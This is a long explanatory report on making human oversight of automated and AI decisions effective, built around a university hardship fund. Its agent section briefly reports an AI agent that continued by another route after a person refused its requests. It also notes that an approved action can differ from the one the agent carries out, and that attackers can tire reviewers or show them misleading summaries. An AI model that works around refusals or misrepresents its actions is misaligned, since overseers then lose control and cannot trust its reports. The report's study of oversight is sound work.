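Some participants received no advice. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

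Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without advice, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic model led participants to discriminate against both women and Italians.

Participants did not always follow the advice. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. They therefore lost much of the benefit of the advice and still took on some of its bias. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

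The 13 professionals who were interviewed tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the advice. The models were simple and the tasks artificial, but the study still gives a reason not to rely on a human decision-maker to remove bias. The university should test its scores for bias before any officer sees them.

People may also fail to notice ordinary errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment that Sele and Chugunova ran in autumn 2021. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's maths results from short profiles. The students could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people. They did not know that the two sets were almost identical.

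When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the algorithm. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them less. Letting them adjust the estimates therefore made the algorithm more acceptable but did not protect against its worst mistakes. However, the students had little information beyond a short profile.

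### Advice over several years

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how people's use of advice changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The AI gave a yes-or-no result and moved scans with suspected clots to the front of the queue, but the radiologists made the diagnosis. Across more than 100,000 scans, they agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones.

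The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because a radiologist and the AI can agree and both be wrong. These figures are also averages, and some radiologists still rejected half of the positive results after years of use.

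Follow-up scans within 30 days provide some evidence. Where a radiologist had rejected a positive result from the AI, the disagreement did not recur on any follow-up scan. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. But treatment may have dissolved some of those clots, and only 3.8% of patients had a second scan. To know whether growing agreement is good news, a hospital needs cases for which it can establish the right answer.

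In older experiments, clinicians made worse decisions when they were given wrong advice. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes one in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. Clinicians with and without an algorithm's recommendations did about equally well, and both groups did worse than the algorithm alone. When the recommendation was wrong, those who saw it did worse than those who did not. In another experiment, bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Barot suggests that such advice may influence people because they have not yet formed their own view, rather than because they defer to machines.

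### Judging first, and other remedies

If that is right, the officer should decide before seeing the score and then have a chance to reconsider. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. However, this part of the experiment could not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a case twice, so it did not isolate the effect of judging first.

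Judging a case before seeing the score should help most where people accept advice too readily. It may do harm where they already trust themselves too much, because committing to an answer can make them less willing to change it. It also doesn't stop them from counting shared evidence twice. Its most dependable benefit is a record of what the officer would have decided without the score, which lets the university check whether the score improves decisions. If two judgements on every case would take too long, the one application in twenty suggested earlier could provide this record.

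Organisations can force people to reflect by making them judge the case first, wait for the AI's advice or request it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI. But less reliance does not always mean better decisions. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so a measure that only made them more sceptical could have widened the gap. An organisation should find out whether its staff rely on the AI too much or too little before it chooses a remedy.

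Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. In their 2026 review, they linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but did not report a similar link for gains over the better of the person and the AI. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. For example, a person may accept "large regular income" as a good reason to refuse a grant without asking where the money came from.

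An AI's explanations may help more when people learn whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and gave participants no feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 standard deviations better, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

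None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so other differences may explain the result. Feedback also has to be accurate and reasonably prompt, which is difficult for hardship grants because the fund rarely learns what happened to students it refused. The university could instead have officers practise on old applications that a panel has carefully decided, and show them the panel's answer after each one. Officers would see how often they and the software were right, and which kinds of cases each got wrong.

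### A score or a recommendation

A score gives the probability that a student qualifies. A recommendation such as "refuse" also includes a judgement about which mistakes are worse. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong payment, as in the earlier example, the officer should pay a student who has a 30% chance of qualifying, but software that recommends the more likely answer would recommend refusing.

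The officer may therefore accept the software's assessment of the facts and still disagree with its recommendation. In the experiment, radiologists' treatment choices implied that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed disease. If a hospital's software weights both errors equally, its doctors will have good reason to override it in borderline cases. The organisation should decide explicitly how bad each error is and build that into the recommendation, or show staff the score and tell them how to weigh the errors.

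The format seems to matter less for accuracy. The 2024 review found no significant effect from showing people the algorithm's confidence, and in the fact-checking experiment a traffic-light signal did about as well as an exact estimate. But a yes-or-no recommendation makes a borderline case look the same as a clear one, so the officer cannot tell which applications deserve more time.

### Settling disagreements

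In version A, the officer's decision stands when it differs from the software's. The university could instead ask a second officer to settle these cases. Suppose the officer and the software each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and the second officer is right in 90% of the disputed cases.

| | Errors independent | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 10 | 60 |
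| Disagreements for the second officer | 180 | 80 |
| Second officer's mistakes | 18 | 8 |
| Total mistakes | 28 | 68 |

If the first officer and the software make independent errors, the second officer prevents most of them. If both tend to misread the same applications, the second officer has fewer disagreements to settle and more than twice as many mistakes remain. A low rate of disagreement therefore does not necessarily mean there are few mistakes. The first officer must also judge without seeing the software's score, because an officer who has adjusted to it will disagree less often, which hides some of the mistakes.

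A formula can also combine the two judgements. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements have often outperformed either alone. In the radiology experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination would have been more accurate than 86% of them. A formula can account for evidence that both judgements rely on, which people find difficult, but it needs enough past cases with reliable answers to set the weights.

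People may also change their answers once they know that a formula will use them. An officer who is 70% sure that a student qualifies may report 100% to make an award more likely. If the formula gives the officer's judgement so little weight that it rarely changes the result, the university will struggle to show that a person played a meaningful part in the decision.

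## Supervising an algorithm that decides by itself

In the worked example, the university let software decide the small-grant applications and gave the officer only the power to correct it. Each week the software decides roughly 36 of these applications and refuses nine. The university still has to settle what the officer looks at, what should prompt them to act and what they can do about a mistake.

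### The oversight cycle

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and, if so, intervenes. The next round of monitoring shows whether the intervention worked.

Human oversight can fail at several points, so a better screen solves only part of the problem. For example, the officer's screen might show the aunt's transfer as £2,400 of income for a student who usually earns £700 a month. An officer who skims a long list may miss it, and one who notices it may mistake it for wages. An officer who suspects a mistake may still lack the time to phone the student or the authority to reverse the refusal.

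Gaube and colleagues want at least three layers of oversight: correcting individual outputs in real time, examining the system's behaviour across many cases, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. In one of their examples, software scores job applicants' video interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and can lower applicants' scores. The hiring manager gets a warning about transcription errors and can ignore a score. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups and can stop the scoring. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment and can also stop the scoring.

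When the researchers documented these roles, they found a risk that each overseer would leave a problem to the others. In their example, all three still decide for themselves when to intervene. An organisation should also set a threshold, such as a gap between groups' average scores, at which the technician must stop the scoring.

### The parts of a supervision scheme

For the small grants, a full scheme could look like this:

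| Part | In the hardship fund | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fixed in advance | At most £5,000 paid out a week and six refusals sent a night | Mistakes within the limits |
| Live monitoring | The officer reads the planned payments before the night run | Mistakes that do not show on the list |
| Alarms | The software warns the officer after 15 refusals in a week | Small or slow changes |
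| Random checks | The officer decides 25 past applications a month from scratch | Most individual mistakes |
| Reversal of single decisions | A student can ask the officer for a fresh decision | Students who do not ask |
| Stop procedure | The officer or an alarm halts the night run | Decisions already sent |
| Separate reviewer | A colleague in another department compares groups' refusal rates each term | Mistakes that affect all groups equally |

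A spending limit caps how much money the fund can lose to a fault, but wrong refusals cost the fund nothing, so they need a separate limit. If the software may send only six refusals a night, the seventh is held until the officer reviews it. More than six may mean something is wrong, so the officer must then approve each further refusal rather than only being able to switch the software off.

Limits can also hide a fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper on the operators of automated plants, warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so operators may not notice the trend until it is out of control. If the software raises its pass mark whenever money runs low, spending stays level and the weekly report looks normal, but the software refuses students with good claims. The officer therefore needs to see the pass mark as well as the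 spending.

Alarms work best for large, sudden changes. The software normally refuses about a quarter of the 36 applications it handles each week. An alarm set at 15 refusals a week would go off by chance about once a year. If a fault doubled the refusal rate to 50%, the alarm would have an 88% chance of going off in the first week. If the rate rose only to 35%, the chance would be 25% in any one week. The misreading of family transfers, which affects about 2% of applicants, would hardly change the count.

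Setting the alarm at 13 would catch more faults, but it would also go off by chance about five times a year, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Somebody also has to notice if the alarm itself breaks, a need Bainbridge described as "alarms on alarms". The software could send the officer a short message after every run to confirm that it had made its checks, so a morning without a message would be a warning.

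When the officer reverses a decision, they should record the reason and look for similar cases. If the algorithm wrongly refused a student because of a gift from an aunt, the officer should search for other refusals that followed a large one-time transfer. Otherwise only the students who complain get their money.

Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown wherever a system can be stopped easily and with little loss. Halting the small grants for a night makes students wait a day, so the alarm can halt the run without the officer's approval. Other systems cannot stop completely without serious harm. An aircraft has to stay in the air, and an agency that halted every benefit payment would leave people without food. Such an agency needs a way to stop new decisions while existing payments continue. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and said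 that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

The stop procedure should name a deputy who can halt the run when the officer is away, and specify who decides applications while it is halted. It should also cover decisions already sent out. If a fault began on 3 March and the officer stopped the run on 12 March, someone has to reopen the decisions made between those dates.

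### How many decisions to check

Random checks can find faults that neither the alarms nor the applicants have noticed. The number of checks depends on how common the errors are and how many of them the checker recognises. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong and the checker recognises a share *r* of the errors they see, the probability that *n* checks find at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *e* × *r*)ⁿ

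Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong and the officer checks 300:

- if the officer recognises every error, the probability is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%
- if the officer recognises half, it is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 78%

Careful checks can take less time in total than quick ones because fewer are needed. An officer who recognises half the errors would have to check about 600 decisions to get back to 95%, which would take 120 hours at 12 minutes each. If a phone call added six minutes to each check and allowed the officer to recognise every error, 300 checks would be enough, and they would take 90 hours.

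The number of checks hardly depends on how many decisions the software makes, so sampling saves most where the volume is high:

| | Decisions a year | Hours to review all | Hours to check 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hardship grants | 1,800 | 360 | 60 |
| A public agency's claims | 30,000 | 6,000 | 60 |

But checking a sample does little for people whose cases are not in it. If 18 of the 1,800 hardship decisions are wrong, 300 checks will include about three of them, and the other 15 will stand unless a student objects or the officer traces them to the same cause as an error in the sample. The algorithm may also be making errors even if the officer finds none in the sample. Finding no errors in 300 checks makes an error rate above 1% unlikely if the officer recognises every error, but if the officer recognises only half, it makes only a rate above 2% unlikely.

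Spreading the checks over the year delays the discovery of small faults. With 25 checks a month and an officer who recognises every error, the university has a 93% chance of finding a fault within a month if it affects 10% of decisions, but only 22% if it affects 1%. The university should do a larger batch of checks right after a software update.

The university should also decide which errors it most wants to find. Only about 75 of 300 random checks would be of refusals, which gives a 53% chance of finding an error if 1% of refusals are wrong. The university should therefore sample refusals separately. A small sample is enough for a group where it suspects a high error rate. If the software is wrong about 14% of students with irregular wages, checking 20 students from that group gives a 95% chance of finding an error.

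### Why watching is hard

Organisations often expect more from people monitoring a live system than they can manage. Bainbridge studied process plants, where designers had automated the work because they considered operators unreliable, then left the operators to watch for faults. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

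The half-hour figure does not apply directly to the hardship officer, who is not watching a dial, but the officer also has to catch rare errors. If 1% of the 36 weekly decisions are wrong, the officer sees one wrong decision about every three weeks, among about a hundred right ones. Gaube and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of 75 years of vigilance research, say that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They add that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding staff who accept outputs quickly.

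Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the task itself. An organisation automates decisions because the computer can make them better, using more information than a person can. The person therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the person must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. For the hardship fund, this is a reason to prefer a simple points system to a slightly more accurate model whose decisions nobody can trace.

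Operators who only supervise also lose skill, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Even an experienced operator needs time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators in manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't.

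More recently, Gaube and colleagues raise the same concern, citing a 2025 study of the risk that endoscopists (doctors who examine patients with a camera) lose skill after working with AI. They attribute the general problem to less practice, missing feedback and people's tendency to leave the thinking to the system.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The random checks can provide this practice if the officer decides each application before seeing the software's answer. Deciding 25 applications this way takes five hours a month. Bainbridge's last irony was that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

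### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Later experiments tested the related prediction that the more a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. This is known as the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of the task or also took over later stages, such as choosing what to do.

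In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise results in which more automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but worse performance after a failure and less awareness of the situation. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown.

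The pattern was strongest when software went from analysing information to choosing the action, as it does between version A and version B of the hardship fund. But only six experiments compared systems of both kinds, and at most three of them measured how people coped with a breakdown.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to complex work. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In one of the others, air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any measure. In another, military personnel did worse in routine operation as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction.

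Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator of a power plant, with software that guided them through procedures at different degrees of automation. With more automation, the operators were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

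Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that helped the operators kept working, and more help from working software could well make a plant failure easier to handle. The experiment had eight crews, perhaps too few to show a difference, and did not measure routine performance. It measured awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues still regard the effect's relevance to real workplaces as an open question.

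The two kinds of failure call for different preparation. If rents suddenly rise and applications become unusual, working software may help the officer cope, as it helped the nuclear crews. But if the software itself starts refusing good applications, the officer's situation is closer to that of the participants in the pooled experiments. No experiment has shown how badly a trained officer would then perform, but regular practice at deciding applications by hand is a small burden compared with finding out in October that nobody can do it.

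A second tool that flags suspicious decisions can help, but it has a similar weakness. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulation of air traffic control in which software highlighted possible conflicts between aircraft. The highlighting could help people when more advanced automation failed. When the highlighting failed too, they detected fewer of the failures, apparently because they had relied on it to show them where to look. If the hardship software flags doubtful refusals for the officer, some of the random checks should cover refusals it didn't flag.

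It is also unclear how far this applies to generative AI. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that the classic effects were observed in people trained for limited tasks, while generative AI carries out all four stages of almost any task for untrained people.

### Oversight as a job

The study by Faas and colleagues of tutors reviewing an AI learning assistant shows what it is like to do this work for months, which laboratory studies rarely do. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, far more than the tutors could read as they happened. Reviewing them later let the tutors skip most and keep the workload manageable, but they found the work repetitive, and several called it boring or tedious.

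In week 9, the researchers changed the tutors' software in six ways:

| Change | How it worked out |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting cases |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but tutors wanted them more often |
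| One update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors wanted continuing changes |
| Messages to students | Allowed more direct corrections, but students could not reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Little used for its purpose, though one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |

The tutors had only about three weeks with the new version, and the end of term may have affected their answers. Still, the study found that nobody had told the tutors how the assistant should behave, a problem that no screen design could fix. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to set the standard and take responsibility for it. In the hardship fund, two officers who disagree about whether a family gift counts as income will correct the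 software in opposite directions until the university decides.

The popular filter also interferes with sampling, because if tutors choose the conversations that interest them, the share with errors is a poor guide to the share in the rest. An organisation can assign a random sample first to keep the statistics sound, then let reviewers choose additional cases for variety.

### When the system is an AI agent

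Suppose the university replaces the hardship software with an AI agent. For each application, the agent reads the documents, looks up the student's record, writes to a landlord or sponsor, makes a payment and updates the accounts. If each application takes 40 steps, and the agent gets 99.5% of steps right with independent errors, about 18% of applications will contain at least one error.

The officer could approve every step, but 36 applications a week would require 1,440 approvals, or six hours a week at 15 seconds each. The officer could also easily approve something harmful, because the step on the screen may not include the information needed to judge it. For example, the agent may read a student's medical letter and then email the landlord to ask for more time to pay. Each step looks reasonable, but the email may reveal the student's illness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden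 Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that agents add to ordinary permission requests. It also cites work showing that the action a person approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

People soon stop reading an agent's approval requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent, and that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Frequent approval is therefore weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

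Asking reviewers more often can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention runs down with every request, and finds that the safest number of requests is lower than the maximum. This result comes from a model rather than from observing people, but it agrees with the incident reports. Attackers could also tire reviewers deliberately or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It describes a move towards a mix of methods, in which people review the agent's plan before it starts, check irreversible actions and redirect the agent during the task.

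Oversight has to rely more on limits set in advance, because they apply to every step, no matter how fast the agent acts or how tired the officer is. They can also cover totals that no single request shows. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple order for such rules, based on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. The system first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. For the hardship agent, the rules might be:

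- Block: changing a student's bank details, sending health information to anyone outside the university, or paying one student more than £150 a term in total.
- Allow: reading the application, checking the student's record, drafting letters and paying up to £150 into an account the university has already verified.
- Ask the officer: paying a new account, or writing to a landlord or sponsor.

Without the limit on total payments, an agent could make three payments of £150, each of which looks acceptable on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. For instance, an agent may need to read a medical letter to judge hardship but have no right to mention it in an email.

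People may find it difficult to write good limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether users could protect themselves with rules written in advance. The rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than asking users at the time. But only 26 of the 140 rules settled anything beforehand, and the other 114 told the agent to ask. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, users had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rules that postpone the decision than about firm limits. The paper also found that broad categories cover both useful and harmful actions, and suggests rules that specify the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. An organisation can have trained staff write the rules and test them on past cases, which an individual user rarely does.

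Agents may also try to get around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one person described refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued by another route. They could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. The hardship agent should therefore stop and report to the officer after a second refusal on the same application. A limit on the number of steps per application would also catch an agent that keeps trying.

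Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause a new error. If it has paid a student but not yet updated the accounts, the next run may pay the student again. The stop procedure should specify which steps the agent must complete or undo before it halts.

In random checks, the officer should read the record of a whole application, since a sample of single steps would miss the email that revealed an illness. If a check finds harm that the limits allowed, the university should tighten the limits. If the officer approves nearly every request for one kind of action and the checks find no problems with it, the university can let the agent take that action without asking, so the officer has more time for requests that need thought.

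## Testing whether the human involvement works

The hardship fund's alarms, referrals and random checks help students only if the officer turns wrong decisions into right ones. An organisation can test this in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Can the person change the outcome?
2. Do they have the information, time and authority to judge it?
3. Do they notice errors that someone has planted for the test?
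4. Do the person and the software together make fewer mistakes than either would alone?

If a reversed refusal never reaches the payment system, there is no point in measuring how many bad refusals the officer notices.

### Whether the person can change the outcome

The university can enter an invented applicant, let the software refuse the application and have the officer reverse the refusal. Someone then checks whether the payment would go out. The exercise should also cover stopping a payment and halting the whole night run, and the officer's deputy should complete the exercise too.

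*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a tool from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing the record. A trial run would reveal the missing instructions in a few minutes.

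Some organisations do not know that they need to test whether their human involvement works. Britain's ICO spoke to over 30 employers about recruitment software and reported its findings on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman. Many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, and Chambers reports that employers did not realise this.

### Information, time and authority

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (the information needed to judge the system), self-control and intentions that fit the role. According to that earlier work, oversight fails if any one of them is missing. The trial run tests only causal power.

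The university can test the officer's information by asking the officer how the score would change without the aunt's transfer, then running the software to check the answer. The Dutch tool also includes questions about whether reviewers have information about the case that the algorithm lacks, and whether they could decide the case without the algorithm.

Review time is easy to check from the system's logs. If the documents take at least four minutes to read and the typical review lasts 40 seconds, the officer is not reading them. The Dutch authority sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but suggests going through the process with reviewers to estimate how long they need. The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work.

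Authority also depends on what people expect to happen when they use it. At the Polish job centres described earlier, a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrected profiles and that they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want organisations that measure staff by the number of cases they finish to ensure that overriding the system doesn't harm anyone's career.

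Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, but the university still needs a record of overrides to run the later tests. If only overrides require an explanation, the officer saves work by agreeing with the software. One precaution is to ask for a short reason in a sample of agreements as well as overrides.

### Planted errors

Oversight needs to be tested because reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether it works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident but missed defects with no visible symptoms, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

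Airports test screeners' attention with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar checkpoints for people who supervise automated decisions in its 2025 report. The Dutch authority calls the technique "mystery shopping".

At the hardship fund, a colleague could take old applications for which the right decision is known, change the names and attach a wrong software decision to some of them. The errors should resemble those the software makes, such as counting a gift as income. The other applications should carry the right decision, because an officer who overruled the software every time would catch every planted error. The colleague must also make sure that no test case leads to a real letter or payment.

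Suppose the officer corrects 16 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 26% and 55%. The test may also overstate the officer's usual catch rate. It includes only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and the officer may check more carefully when errors appear several times a day than at the normal rate of one every three weeks. Planting only one or two errors a week reduces this effect but makes the test last for months.

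Officers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. The university should use the results to improve training and the screen before it uses them to judge anyone.

### The final error rate

In an earlier example, an officer corrected 40 mistakes but added 45. The same count works for any error rate. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *s* the catch rate and *f* the wrong-override rate. The person leaves a share 1 − *s* of the software's mistakes uncorrected, which contributes *e*(1 − *s*) to the final error rate. The software gets a share 1 − *e* of cases right, and the person turns a share *f* of those into mistakes, which contributes (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore:

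*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the software gets 5% of cases wrong, and the officer catches 40% of those mistakes but wrongly overrides 4% of the right decisions:

(0.05 × 0.60) + (0.95 × 0.04) = 0.030 + 0.038 = 6.8%

In 1,000 cases, the officer corrects 20 of the software's 50 mistakes and adds 38 new ones. The software alone would have done better. For the officer to help, the corrections must outnumber the new mistakes, so (1 − *e*)*f* must be smaller than *es*. That gives a limit for *f*:

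*f* < *es* ÷ (1 − *e*) = 0.02 ÷ 0.95 = about 2.1%

The limit falls as the software improves. In the next table, the catch rate is still 40% and the officer's wrong-override rate is 2%.

| Software alone | Software with the officer | Highest wrong-override rate at which the officer helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

An officer who was a useful check on the old software can make its replacement worse without changing how they work.

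The formula weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the 20 corrected mistakes were wrong refusals, each doing 100 units of harm, and the 38 new ones were wrong payments, each doing 20. The officer prevents 2,000 units of harm and causes 760, so the review is worth having even though it increases the number of mistakes. The university should calculate the rates for refusals and awards separately.

Testing whether the officer reduces mistakes takes little work, because only overrides change the result. In the example, the officer overrides 58 decisions in 1,000. A panel can decide those 58 cases without knowing which answer was the officer's. If it agrees with the officer 20 times and with the software 38 times, the officer has added 18 mistakes overall. The random checks are still needed to find the 30 mistakes the officer left alone, since the panel reviews only overrides.

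The fourth test also requires the officer's error rate without the system. Both the EDPS checklist and the Dutch tool suggest having reviewers decide some cases without it. If the officer alone gets 6% of cases wrong, the officer and system together, at 6.8%, have a higher error rate than either alone.

### What a low override rate shows

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers judged for themselves. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether they did. In the table, three officers each override 2% of decisions.

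| Software's error rate | The officer's overrides | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | All correct | 0% |
| 10% | All correct | 8% |
| 10% | Picked at random | 11.6% |

The first officer catches every mistake. The second intervenes carefully but misses four fifths of the mistakes, and the third does harm. An organisation that looked only at the override rate would score all three the same.

Frequent overrides don't prove that human involvement works either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A minimum override rate would be a bad target for the hardship officer, who could meet it by changing good decisions.

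Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. A sudden change is more informative than the level. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% after a software update, the software may have improved, or its new screen may have hidden something the officer used to notice. Planted errors can help distinguish between these explanations.

### The EDPS and Dutch tools

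The EDPS's 2025 report lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, each of which can become a test. The checks in the right-hand column are suggestions for the hardship fund.

| Mistaken assumption | A check |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Enter applications with new types of expense |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | See whether those applications reach the officer |
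| Automation does not influence human judgement | Compare the officer's decisions before and after seeing the score |
| Supervised decisions are not automated | Look for evidence that the officer weighed anything besides the score |
| People have the authority to decide | Ask what happened after the last override |
| People and machines do better together | Compare the error rates of the officer, the software and both |
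| People have the means to override | Reverse a test refusal |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Plant errors with plausible explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Measure the software's errors before launch |
| People know what to do | Give two officers the same ten cases |
| People are able to do it | Plant errors late in the day |
| People's intentions fit the role | Check whether targets reward speed |

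Human involvement can fail whether people share a task with an algorithm or supervise it. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations led to worse choices when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. Investigators also faulted Uber's design for not doing enough to keep the driver's attention on the road.

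The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and says it is not a formal compliance test. The first part covers any system that may affect individuals, including systems that only make recommendations. Under this part, organisations should measure things such as error detection and override frequency, and report regularly to management. More than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, with a documented way to settle disagreements. After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause rather than someone to blame.

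The second part applies where operators can intervene. They should be able to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. The organisation should plant errors only where this would not harm anyone or impair the operators' work, and should record how accurately and quickly the operators respond.

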